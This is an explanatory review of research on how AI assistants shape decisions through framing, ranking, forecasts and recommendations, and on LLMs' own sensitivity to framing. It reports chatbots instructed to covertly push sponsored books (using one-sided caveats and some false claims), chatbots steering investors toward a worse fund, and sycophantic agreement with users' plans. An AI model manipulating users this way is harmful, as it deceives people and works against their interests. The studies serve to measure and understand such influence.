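A chatbot with something to sell can do more than choose between equivalent descriptions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked one in five books as sponsored, at random, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

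One group used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one, the chatbot also put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The last column of the table shows how accurately people could name the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

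| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made no clear difference when the chatbot only ranked the books. Telling it to persuade raised the share by another 34 points. With the warning and labels, the share was about 6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The five models were about equally effective.

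Afterwards, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots really convinced people, since those who had been persuaded valued their books as much as anyone else. But over 60% of participants preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, and people are presumably easier to steer between options when they care little about any of them. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group.

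### Steering investors toward the worse fund

The book study can't show whether people chose badly, because there was no right book to choose. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used a choice that had a right answer. Participants in their experiment, run from the University of Bayreuth, first decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value.

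If a person invests x each time, the final value is proportional to (x − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee). For someone who invests 45, Fund A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 and Fund B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone who invests 100, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2. Fund A is better for anyone who invests 66 or less, and Fund B is better for anyone who invests more. This is true however the index performs, so the better fund doesn't depend on a person's attitude to risk.

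Of the people who got no advice, 64% picked the better fund. The others first discussed the choice with either a chatbot using GPT-5 mini or a human adviser. Each adviser was randomly assigned to promote one of the two funds, and the human advisers earned a commission if they succeeded.

| Adviser | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Picked the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
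|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human without financial training | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

People who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, but not which fund it profited from. This didn't make them noticeably more resistant to its advice. Knowing more about investing may not have helped much either. Among those who invested at least 67 units, a group with higher average financial literacy, 88% chose correctly without advice, compared with 48% when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. Some of the 88% might have chosen correctly without understanding why, since the right fund also had the lower percentage fee.

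Participants' earnings depended only slightly on their choices. If the index grew at its average rate, choosing the wrong fund cost a person who invested everything about 6 pence, and it cost nobody more than 9 pence. Participants therefore had little reason to check the arithmetic. People choosing a real pension might be more careful, but real fees are often harder to compare.

### How much of this is framing?

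Neither study tested equivalence framing. Such a test would have a chatbot describe the same book or fund in two equivalent ways and keep everything else the same. The 34-point rise in the book study came from everything the chatbots wrote once they had a goal, including false claims in a small number of cases.

Salvi and colleagues classified how the chatbots described the books. Almost every description of a sponsored book used superlatives or emotional language, and the chatbots tailored descriptions to the reader much more often for sponsored books than for the others. They also added caveats to rival books and described them flatly and briefly. On average, the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival.

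The caveats and the flat descriptions were the best predictors of success, ahead of tailoring. These tactics are closest to emphasis framing, although a caveat can also be an argument or a false claim. The chatbots chose their tactics in response to each conversation, so we don't know whether the tactics caused the result. For example, a reader already leaning toward a sponsored book might have given the chatbot less reason to discuss the rivals at length.

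Advisers in the fund study could also use emphasis framing. Fund A had the lower purchase fee and Fund B had the lower percentage fee, so an adviser could promote either fund by talking about its lower fee. Greubel and colleagues found that chatbots discussed fees in 91% of conversations and humans in 81%. But advisers also usually told people which fund to choose, and those who gave a clear recommendation succeeded about 35 percentage points more often. A recommendation would influence a trusting listener even if the descriptions of the funds were balanced.

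Greubel and colleagues could not identify what made the chatbot more effective than people. Neither the kinds of argument it used nor measures of its writing style explained the gap. In one analysis, persuasiveness scores accounted for most of the gap, but GPT-5 mini assigned those scores and had also written the chatbot's advice. Even if the scores are accurate, they don't measure how much of the persuasion came from framing.

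The effect of ranking is easier to isolate. In the book study, putting sponsored books first in a chat raised their share of choices to 27%, about 7 points above chance. The carousel showed only five books at a time, and position might matter more in a longer list. We can't estimate the effect of omission separately, because the chatbots that wrote less about rival books also praised the sponsored ones.

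### When advice changed nothing

In both of these studies, the researchers gave the chatbot a goal. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which the chatbot had none. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some had no advice.

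The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, even though people had rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

The chatbot's tendency to agree may explain this. It endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers. People who talked to an adviser had also stated a provisional amount beforehand, which might have made them less willing to change it.

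AI advice may still affect how much people give. The chatbot group gave an average of £4.60 less than the group without advice, with a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to about £1 more. Maier and colleagues describe their evidence for no difference as weak to moderate, and it was weakest for this comparison. The average could also hide some people giving more and others giving less. More importantly for framing, nobody told the advisers how to describe the donation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a chatbot called it a loss from the winnings or a gain for the charity.

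### When advice reduced bias

A chatbot can also help people resist an irrelevant detail. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that applies behavioral science to policy. The team gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of problems known to produce biased answers. One group had no AI help, a second could consult a chatbot based on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5, and a third had to consult it before answering. A fourth group also had to use the chatbot, but it was instructed to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

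In one problem, a club has booked a hotel room for a meeting, and then a library offers a better room for free. People were more likely to stay with the hotel if the club had already paid $300 than if it had paid a $30 deposit, although neither payment was refundable. The difference was 29 percentage points without AI and 16 among those who had to consult the ordinary chatbot. This problem is closely related to reference points, since a person who still counts the $300 as hers may see leaving the hotel as a loss.

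The ordinary chatbot also helped when a good decision had turned out badly. Participants imagined being taxi drivers who had chosen the more reliable route to the airport and still arrived late. The bad outcome raised the share who would switch to the less reliable route by 32 percentage points among people without AI, and by 10 points among those who had to consult the chatbot. The chatbot also greatly reduced the influence of a random number on people's estimates of daily births in the United States, though possibly just by giving them the answer.

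The fourth group's chatbot, which was meant to help people think for themselves, didn't clearly reduce any of these three biases, though it did make people's answers to two moral dilemmas more consistent.

The ordinary chatbot increased bias on one problem. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one. The decoy lowered the share choosing the cheap option by about 10 percentage points without AI, and by about 30 points among people who had to consult the chatbot. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot identified the decoy as a sales trick but still recommended the combined subscription because it was better than the decoy.

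These results need some caution because many people dropped out. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to use the ordinary chatbot and 65% of those who had to use the reflective one. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, the dropouts could greatly shrink or reverse some of the effects. People who had used a chatbot also did no better than the others when they later faced new sunk-cost and decoy problems without it. The trial did not include a problem that described the same outcomes as gains and as losses.

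### What remains untested

None of these experiments combines a change of frame with substantial stakes. Pilli and Nallur's problems were hypothetical, the books cost $10 or less, choosing the wrong fund cost pennies, and the donors would give money only if they won a lottery. Each experiment also lasted a single session. A person who uses the same assistant for months might learn to notice its habits, or trust it more and stop checking.

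It is also unclear whether a chat makes framing stronger or weaker than a printed page. Pilli and Nallur compared their results with earlier studies, but they did not randomly assign people to read the same problem in a chat or on a form. Because their chatbot was scripted, they also couldn't observe what happens when a user asks follow-up questions, which might lead an assistant to describe the options the other way as well.

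The $110/$100 bet would make a simple test. One chatbot could describe the results as changes from the person's current wealth, and another could treat the $100 as already spent. Both would list the options in the same order and recommend neither. If people could win or lose their own money, any difference in how many people accepted the bet would be due to the frame.

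## Can an AI's forecast or recommendation become the reference point?

An assistant can shift a reference point without rewording the options. If it predicts that a user's car will sell for $10,000, she may see an offer of $9,500 as a loss, because the forecast has changed what she expects to get. If it advises a doctor to order a test, and she skips the test and misses an illness, she may compare the result with what would have happened if she had ordered it. A forecast changes the reference point only if the user believes it, but a recommendation can influence a doctor even if she thinks it is wrong.

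### Forecasting the user's own choice

A forecast of what the user will do could be self-fulfilling in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, where the person considering the $110/$100 bet prefers to do whatever she already expects to do.

Whether an assistant predicts that she will take the bet or decline it, she does what it predicts if she believes it. A developer who checked only the accuracy of these forecasts would find no fault with either. But declining is the better plan for her, and she would choose it if she made the plan herself.

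The forecast would have to be very convincing, because she prefers to bet only if she puts her chance of betting above about 76%. That threshold depends on how much gain–loss utility matters compared with the money itself. It assumes η = 1 and λ = 2, where Abeler and colleagues use η for the weight on gains and ηλ for the weight on losses. With η = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 67%. With η below 0.11, she bets regardless of what she expected, because the bet's $5 advantage outweighs her loss aversion.

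People may not trust AI predictions that much. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments with 1,305 people. In one of them, participants who knew nothing about an AI's track record guessed that it predicted choices correctly about 62% of the time. A person who was evenly split about the bet and trusted the assistant's forecast to that degree would stay below both thresholds. Some users will trust an assistant more than this, especially one that has often been right about them.

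The supposed AI predictions changed what many participants did. They could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Between 42% and 45% still took only Box B, compared with 15% when a random process had filled it. In hypothetical scenarios, such as a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

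Philosophers call this choice Newcomb's problem. Naito and Shirado think that many participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. If so, taking only Box B pays more on average when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The average guess of 62% was slightly below that threshold, and the people who left the dollar did not rate the AI as clearly more accurate than the others did. Participants had not seen the prediction when they chose, so they could not have used it as a reference point.

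In the last experiment, participants played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the other half, only Box B. The AI's accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the improvement came from the group predicted to take both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so they could have learned that taking it alone paid nothing. Learning can't be the whole explanation, since 31% still took only Box B in the final round.

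### Showing people the prediction

A better test shows people the prediction before they choose. In *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024) asked 754 people how much of 200 points, worth £2, they would give to a stranger. A statistical model used their age, income and other personal details to predict whether they would give 0–50, 51–100 or 101–200 points.

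People who saw no prediction gave 35.8% of their points on average, and those who saw one gave 31.5%. Seeing the prediction had no significant effect on how far gifts fell outside the predicted range, and people whose gifts fell inside it gave less. If people had treated the range as a standard to meet, their gifts should have moved toward it.

In a third group, an earlier participant had decided whether to pass on the prediction. When this person withheld it, gifts, measured as a percentage of the endowment, averaged 6.7 points lower than in the group that received no prediction. A figure that people never saw can't have been their reference point. Gorny and colleagues suspected that people dislike being predicted and react against it. One result partly supports this: predictions pushed gifts further below the predicted range among participants who scored high on a scale of resistance to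 being controlled. But this dislike doesn't explain why people gave less when someone had withheld the prediction from them.

The predictions were also not very informative. The model was right about 62% of the time in testing, but always predicting the middle range would have been right for about 70% of the decisions in its data. Participants learned only that the model was 85% better than guessing at random.

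*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) found that people shifted their behavior toward an algorithm's predictions about them, even when the predictions were wrong. In the experiment, an investor could give a borrower 10 units of money, which became 30, and the borrower then decided how much to return. An algorithm predicted whether the borrower would return more than 10. Borrowers who learned of the prediction moved their repayments toward it.

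Bauer and Gill offer two explanations. Borrowers may start from the prediction when guessing what others expect of them. And if an investor hands over the money despite a bad prediction, the borrower can conclude that the investor doesn't much mind losing it. Both explanations concern what other people expect of the borrower rather than what the borrower expects to receive. The method may also have enlarged the effect. Each borrower stated a repayment for both possible predictions, and being asked twice may have suggested that the answers should differ.

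### When advice sets the standard

The second route is the subject of a model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to test a patient. Testing a healthy patient costs c₁, missing an illness costs c₂, and the right decision costs nothing. If p is the probability of illness, testing costs (1 − p)c₁ on average and skipping the test costs pc₂. She should therefore skip it when

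p ≤ c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

If c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, she should skip the test when the risk is 25% or lower.

An algorithm now advises her, using information she doesn't have. The advice helps her estimate p, as any good evidence would. McLaughlin and Spiess add a penalty that she feels when she goes against the advice and turns out to be wrong. Call it Δ₂ if she skips a recommended test and misses an illness, and Δ₁ if she orders a test against advice and the patient is healthy. The highest risk at which she skips the test becomes

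c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂) after advice to test, and

(c₁ + Δ₁)/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁) after advice not to test.

Loss aversion can produce these penalties. Suppose the doctor compares each outcome with the one she would have got by following the advice. If she skips a recommended test and the patient is ill, she loses 3, which counts as 6 when λ = 2. If the patient is healthy, she gains 1, which counts as 1. She therefore skips the test only if 6p ≤ 1 − p, or p ≤ 1/7. In general, Δ₁ = (λ − 1)c₁ and Δ₂ = (λ − 1)c₂.

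| Advice | Highest risk at which she skips the test |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| Test | 14% |
| Don't test | 40% |

Suppose the doctor has taken the advice into account and puts the risk at 20%. At that risk, she should skip the test, but if the advice was to test, she orders it anyway. The advice then counts twice, once in her estimate of the risk and again in how much risk she will accept. As a result, her own observations, such as how the patient looks, influence the decision less than they should.

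Fear of blame can also lead people to follow an algorithm's advice too closely, even when the advice isn't their psychological reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who harms a patient after ignoring an algorithm may face a lawsuit, whereas one who orders a needless test rarely does. Presenting the advice more neutrally might reduce a sense of loss but would not remove the legal risk.

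### Withholding some recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes answer "don't know". In their simple example, a person and an algorithm each receive a different random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action if its number is above one-half and the risky action otherwise. In the version with "don't know", it gives that answer when its number is between one-third and two-thirds. The table shows the average loss if either mistake counts as a loss of 1 and "don't know" carries no penalty.

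| Possible advice | Loss without loss aversion | Loss when λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Safe or risky | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Safe, risky or "don't know" | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In this example, advice helps even a loss-averse person. Following it too closely adds 0.014 to her loss, about a ninth of the reduction the advice could have given her. Adding "don't know" reduces her loss by 0.049, compared with 0.042 for a person without loss aversion. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving people more of the algorithm's information, and only a little from sparing them the penalty. But McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if the penalties are large enough, giving advice can be worse than giving none.

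If the algorithm normally reports a percentage risk, withholding it always loses information. Withholding it then helps only in borderline cases, where the score would have done little to help the doctor decide what to do. It can also mislead her if she takes a missing score as a sign of something serious.

Another remedy is to make a particular recommendation less often if people follow it too closely. For example, if doctors are reluctant to overrule advice to test, the algorithm would recommend fewer tests. This improves decisions in the model because the doctor knows the rule and interprets the advice accordingly. But a person who asks an assistant what it would do expects a straight answer. An assistant that followed this rule would sometimes advise against a test it would order itself, which is harder to defend than honestly saying it doesn't know.

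### Do people follow advice too closely?

McLaughlin and Spiess cite several relevant experiments but ran none themselves. Albright found that algorithmic recommendations affected judges' bail decisions and how the judges weighed risks. Other researchers found that people stay closer to an algorithm's advice if they see it before forming their own view. McLaughlin and Spiess's model doesn't account for this, since the penalty for ignoring the advice is the same whenever the advice arrives.

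Investors in a study by Greubel and colleagues often followed a chatbot's advice to choose the worse fund. They may have done so because they believed the fund was better, rather than because they were reluctant to go against a recommendation.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which many participants adopted a pricing algorithm and then often overrode it, especially when following it looked costly, such as after a competitor had undercut their price. This is evidence against a general reluctance to depart from recommendations. It doesn't refute McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, in which people incur a penalty for departing from a recommendation only if they turn out to be wrong. In that model, people readily ignore advice they are sure is bad, but have more reason to follow it when they are unsure.

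### Reference point, anchor or information?

Suppose an assistant estimates that a house is worth $400,000, and the owner then asks for more than she had planned. She may have learned something about the market, which is rational updating. She may have started from the estimate and adjusted too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Or she may now see any price below the estimate as a loss, and only this third explanation is a reference effect.

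Updating should depend on how reliable the estimate is and stop if the owner learns the figure is random. Anchoring can occur even with random figures, and it also affects factual guesses in which nobody gains or loses anything. A reference effect should produce a kink at the estimate, so that a shortfall matters more than an equal surplus. It may also make choices cluster at the exact figure, as when the Bonn students stopped working at €3 or €7.

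Much of what looks like a reference effect may be people's use of information. Graeber and Enke (2026), in *Comparisons*, asked people for the lowest pay they would accept for a given amount of tedious work. In one version, participants knew there was a 50% chance that their answer wouldn't count and they would instead do a preset amount of work for a preset sum. Each extra $10 of preset pay raised the pay they asked for by about $3.40, and each extra 10 minutes of preset work lowered it by about $1.30.

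Graeber and Enke attribute the opposite effects to uncertainty. People don't know exactly what an hour of dull work is worth to them, so they treat the preset job as a guide. They take higher preset pay as a sign that such work deserves more, and a longer preset job at the same pay as a sign that each minute deserves less. In general, people's answers move toward a comparison with someone's decision or its result, and away from a comparison with the circumstances of the decision. If a freelancer asks an assistant what to charge for a ten-hour job, hearing that others charge $600 should raise her price, while hearing that their jobs usually take 20 hours should lower it.

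The same pattern appeared when people estimated the chance that a patient was ill after seeing how another participant had answered a similar question. Loss aversion can't easily explain this, because it is hard to see why anyone would feel a loss when their estimate differed from a stranger's. The effects also shrank by more than 40% when people first worked out what they would charge for many different amounts of work. When people knew the preset job was random, the effect of its length fell by about 69% and the effect of its pay by about 33%. Some of the remaining effect may come from anchoring or habit.

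Graeber and Enke also classified 102 earlier papers and found that 101 fitted their rule. They did the classification themselves and acknowledge that it was partly subjective, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. Their results also don't rule out reference points, since a person can learn from a figure and still dislike falling short of it.

Predicted ratings raise the same difficulty. Bauer and Gill cite work by Adomavicius and colleagues, who found that showing consumers a predicted rating biased the rating they gave afterwards. Anchoring or learning seems a more likely explanation than loss aversion, since a person loses nothing by rating a film below the prediction. If the system then trains on those ratings, its predictions of users' tastes will seem more accurate than they are.

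### When the forecast proves wrong

A forecast can also affect people after they know the outcome. In *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) had 866 people listen to book reviews and judge whether each was favorable. One version of the task had an annoying noise over the recording. Some participants knew from the start which version they would get, and others tossed a coin for it. After eight rounds of their version, they waited at least eight hours and then stated how much more of it they would do for extra pay.

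At the highest pay, people who had got the quiet version by coin toss were willing to do 20% more work than those who had known they would get it. People who had got the noisy version by coin toss were willing to do 25% less than those who had known they would get that one. Everyone now knew what the work was like, so the coin toss should no longer have mattered. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch conclude that people mistook their earlier surprise or disappointment for a quality of the task.

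They also tested whether the coin toss had simply given people a hint about the tasks. Another group read the same instructions as the coin-toss group but had a 99% chance of getting one version, so the result hardly surprised them. They behaved much like the people who had known their version from the start. In a smaller experiment, 87 people returned a week after their coin toss to do the same version again, this time expecting it. Those with the quiet version became less keen on it, and those with the noisy version became less averse to it.

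An assistant's forecast could have a similar effect. If the assistant tells a student that a course is easy and she finds it hard, she may decide that she dislikes the subject. The car dealer's promise works differently because it comes before the buyer has the car, and it raises what the buyer will pay to avoid going without it. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, by contrast, measured opinions that people had formed by trying something.

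They suggest that the same mistake explains some evidence from outside the laboratory. Among new eBay users who lost their first auction, those who had led for longer were more likely to leave the site. In India, a charity improved workers' housing by less than it had planned. Workers who knew the original plans rated their housing worse than workers who had heard of no plans and received no improvements. Neither case involved an AI forecast, and simple disappointment could explain some of the behavior.

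### One figure or a range?

When an assistant is uncertain, it can give a range instead of a single figure. Kőszegi and Rabin's model can handle a range because it lets the reference point be a whole distribution. Suppose an assistant predicts either that a car will sell for $10,000 or that it will sell for $9,000–$11,000, with every price in that range equally likely. The table shows the gain–loss utility of each sale price under each forecast when gains count once and losses twice.

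| Sale price | After a forecast of $10,000 | After a forecast of $9,000–$11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| $9,500 | −1,000 | −1,063 |
| $10,000 | 0 | −250 |
| $10,500 | 500 | 438 |
| $11,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The range never makes the seller feel better than the single figure does. At $10,000 she feels slightly worse, because she had partly expected more and the prices above $10,000 weigh on her more than those below it. But the range removes the kink at $10,000. With the single figure, each extra dollar below $10,000 reduces a loss and each dollar above it only adds a gain, so she has a strong reason to hold out for exactly $10,000. With the range, each extra dollar matters gradually less as the price rises, so no price stands out.

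This assumes that the seller takes the whole range seriously. She might think only of the middle, so that the range works like a single figure, or only of the top, so that most prices disappoint her. A range can also make its lower end seem acceptable. In the experiment by Gorny and colleagues, someone the model predicted would give 51–100 points could give 51 and still match the prediction. The experiment did not include single-figure predictions, so it can't show whether this is why people gave less.

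### Should forecasts be low on purpose?

If disappointment hurts more than a pleasant surprise helps, an assistant might seem kinder by forecasting a little less than it expects. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch cite research on firms that do this with product quality and delivery times, and recommend restraining expectations.

Their evidence supports avoiding inflated forecasts more than it supports giving deliberately low ones. The people who won the quiet task on a coin toss ended up too enthusiastic about it. An assistant that understated every restaurant's quality could likewise leave its users with too high an opinion of the ones they tried.

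People also use forecasts to make decisions. If the seller believes her car will fetch only $9,000, she may gladly accept an offer of $9,300 and never discover that she could have gotten $10,000. A traveler who hears that a train will take longer than it does may drive instead. After enough pleasant surprises, users would learn to expect more than the assistant predicted. The surprises would then stop, and the forecasts would be less useful to anyone who still took them literally.

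## Do language models react to frames themselves?

People usually describe a problem before they ask for advice on it. A patient can write that a treatment has a 60% chance of working or a 40% chance of not working. Both describe the same odds, so if the assistant's recommendation changes with the wording, she is getting advice shaped by her own phrasing. A model can also introduce a frame when it rewords a source, for example by summarizing a neutral report in gloomy terms.

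### High-stakes advice in two wordings

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAMEBENCH-HPS, a benchmark that measures how much a user's wording affects a model's advice. It has 240 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one scenario, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of her $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. A third version, meant to be neutral, gives the "estimated probability of a positive outcome", which still mentions only the good result. Each scenario appears in all three versions at success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, for a total of 2,880 prompts.

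Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each prompt and rated the risk from 1 to 5. The table compares their answers to the gain and loss versions of the same question.

| Model | Recommendation differed | Yes in one version, no in the other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
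| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |
| All seven | 32.4% | 0.63% |

In nearly all the pairs that differed, one of the two answers was "uncertain". The most common change, found in 1,301 of 6,644 pairs, was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. Another 681 pairs went from "yes" to "uncertain". A test that counted only complete reversals would have missed almost all of these changes, even though a user may well act differently if she hears "uncertain" instead of "yes".

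In at least 92% of the cases where the advice changed, the loss wording made it less favorable to the action. In the disease problem, by contrast, describing the options in terms of deaths made people more willing to gamble. That problem describes both options in terms of deaths, whereas these prompts describe only the action the user is considering, so a negative description makes that action look worse, as "20% fat" does for beef.

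The wording also affected the risk ratings, most when success was unlikely. With a 20% chance of success, the loss version raised the average rating by 0.54 points, compared with 0.11 points at 80%. Three people who didn't know which version they were reading also judged that the answers to the loss versions made the action sound riskier, by about a quarter of a point.

### Stating both probabilities

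A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some disagreement between answers is not caused by framing. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran every prompt three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure this variation. They also tried two remedies. The first instructed the models to work out the probabilities of both the good and the bad outcome, and to ignore whether the outcome was phrased positively or negatively. The second, probability canonicalization, rewrote each stated chance to include both probabilities.

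| Comparison | Recommendation differed |
|---|---|
| Same conversational prompt, run again | 7.1% |
| Gain and loss versions | 34.2% |
| Gain and loss versions, with the instruction | 22.8% |
| Gain and loss versions, after canonicalization | 6.7% |

The 7.1% baseline comes from identical prompts, so it doesn't show how often harmless rewording would change the advice. Some of the 34.2% may be a reaction to any rewording at all. But harmless rewording should shift the advice in both directions about equally, and the changes in the main benchmark nearly all went one way.

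Canonicalization reduced disagreement to the baseline almost by construction, because it turns the gain and loss versions of a question into the same text. Any remaining disagreement comes from the model's own randomness. The model is still just as sensitive to frames, but the remedy is practical because a program can rewrite the question before the model reads it. In the experiment, though, a template did the rewriting. Real users mention several probabilities in one message, or write only that something will "probably be fine", and a program would have to interpret such messages correctly.

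The rewritten sentence always put the good outcome first. The opposite order might have produced different advice that was just as consistent. Canonicalization also doesn't correct for a shifted reference point. A description of the $110/$100 bet already gives both outcomes and their chances, so the program has nothing to fill in when a user adds that she thinks of the $100 as already spent.

The three models also ranked differently on the two tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full benchmark, but more than twice as often on the conversational prompts (32.0% against 14.1%). Rankings of models by sensitivity to frames may therefore depend heavily on the scenarios and their wording.

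### Sure things, gambles and memorized problems

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four scenarios based on the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each had a sure option that saved a third of what was at risk and a gamble that saved all or nothing. The models either chose immediately or first opened up to four cards with further details, such as costs and side effects. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model took the sure option when the scenario described losses rather than gains.

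| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, four of the six gaps were larger than the 50-point gap among Tversky and Kahneman's students. Reading more seems to narrow the gap for most models, but most of the details the cards added counted against the gamble. When the models could open three or four cards, they nearly always opened the one about the worst case. A model that leaned toward gambling under the loss wording therefore then read reasons not to gamble, which could shrink the gap even if the model remained just as sensitive to the wording.

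Most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak described in deaths. After reading cards, the models took the sure option 73% and 66% of the time in that scenario, and at least 96.7% of the time in every other. The scenario is almost identical to the disease problem, down to the 600 people, so the models might have learned from the many published accounts of that experiment that people gamble when the outcomes are described in deaths. They might also have reacted to the word "die", since the other scenarios put only money, equipment or forest at risk. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation.

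*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives stronger reasons to worry about memorized problems. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that picks from a list of options and assigns each a probability instead of writing text. Jev's choices barely changed across the original framing problem and an edited version. On the original, it took the certain option every time under the gain wording and 97% of the time under the loss wording. On the edited version, it always took the certain option.

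The probabilities behind those choices moved much more. On the original problem, the loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by 34 points, from roughly 5% to 40%. This is the classic effect, but it was slightly too small to change most of the choices. On the edited problem, the loss wording lowered the probability of the gamble by about 11 points. If Jev had a general tendency to gamble over losses, the probability should have moved in the same direction on both problems. The wording would rarely affect a program that reads only Jev's choices, but it would affect one that acts on the probabilities.

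Another pair of problems in the same study shows that results on a well-known problem can be misleading. Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the well-known version and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited one. A model that has memorized a psychology experiment may reproduce either the human mistake or the textbook correction, and neither shows how it would handle a user's own problem.

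### Are reasoning models immune?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles for money. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the gamble with the higher expected value and hardly reacted to the switch between gains and losses. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reacted strongly to it. Comparisons between open models with different training, such as the standard and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5-7B, suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference.

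This seems to conflict with FRAMEBENCH-HPS, where GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their advice in about a third of pairs. One likely reason is that money gambles have exact payoffs, so a model can calculate expected values and find an answer that doesn't depend on the wording. It can't do that when a user gives a 60% chance of a "positive financial outcome" without mentioning an amount.

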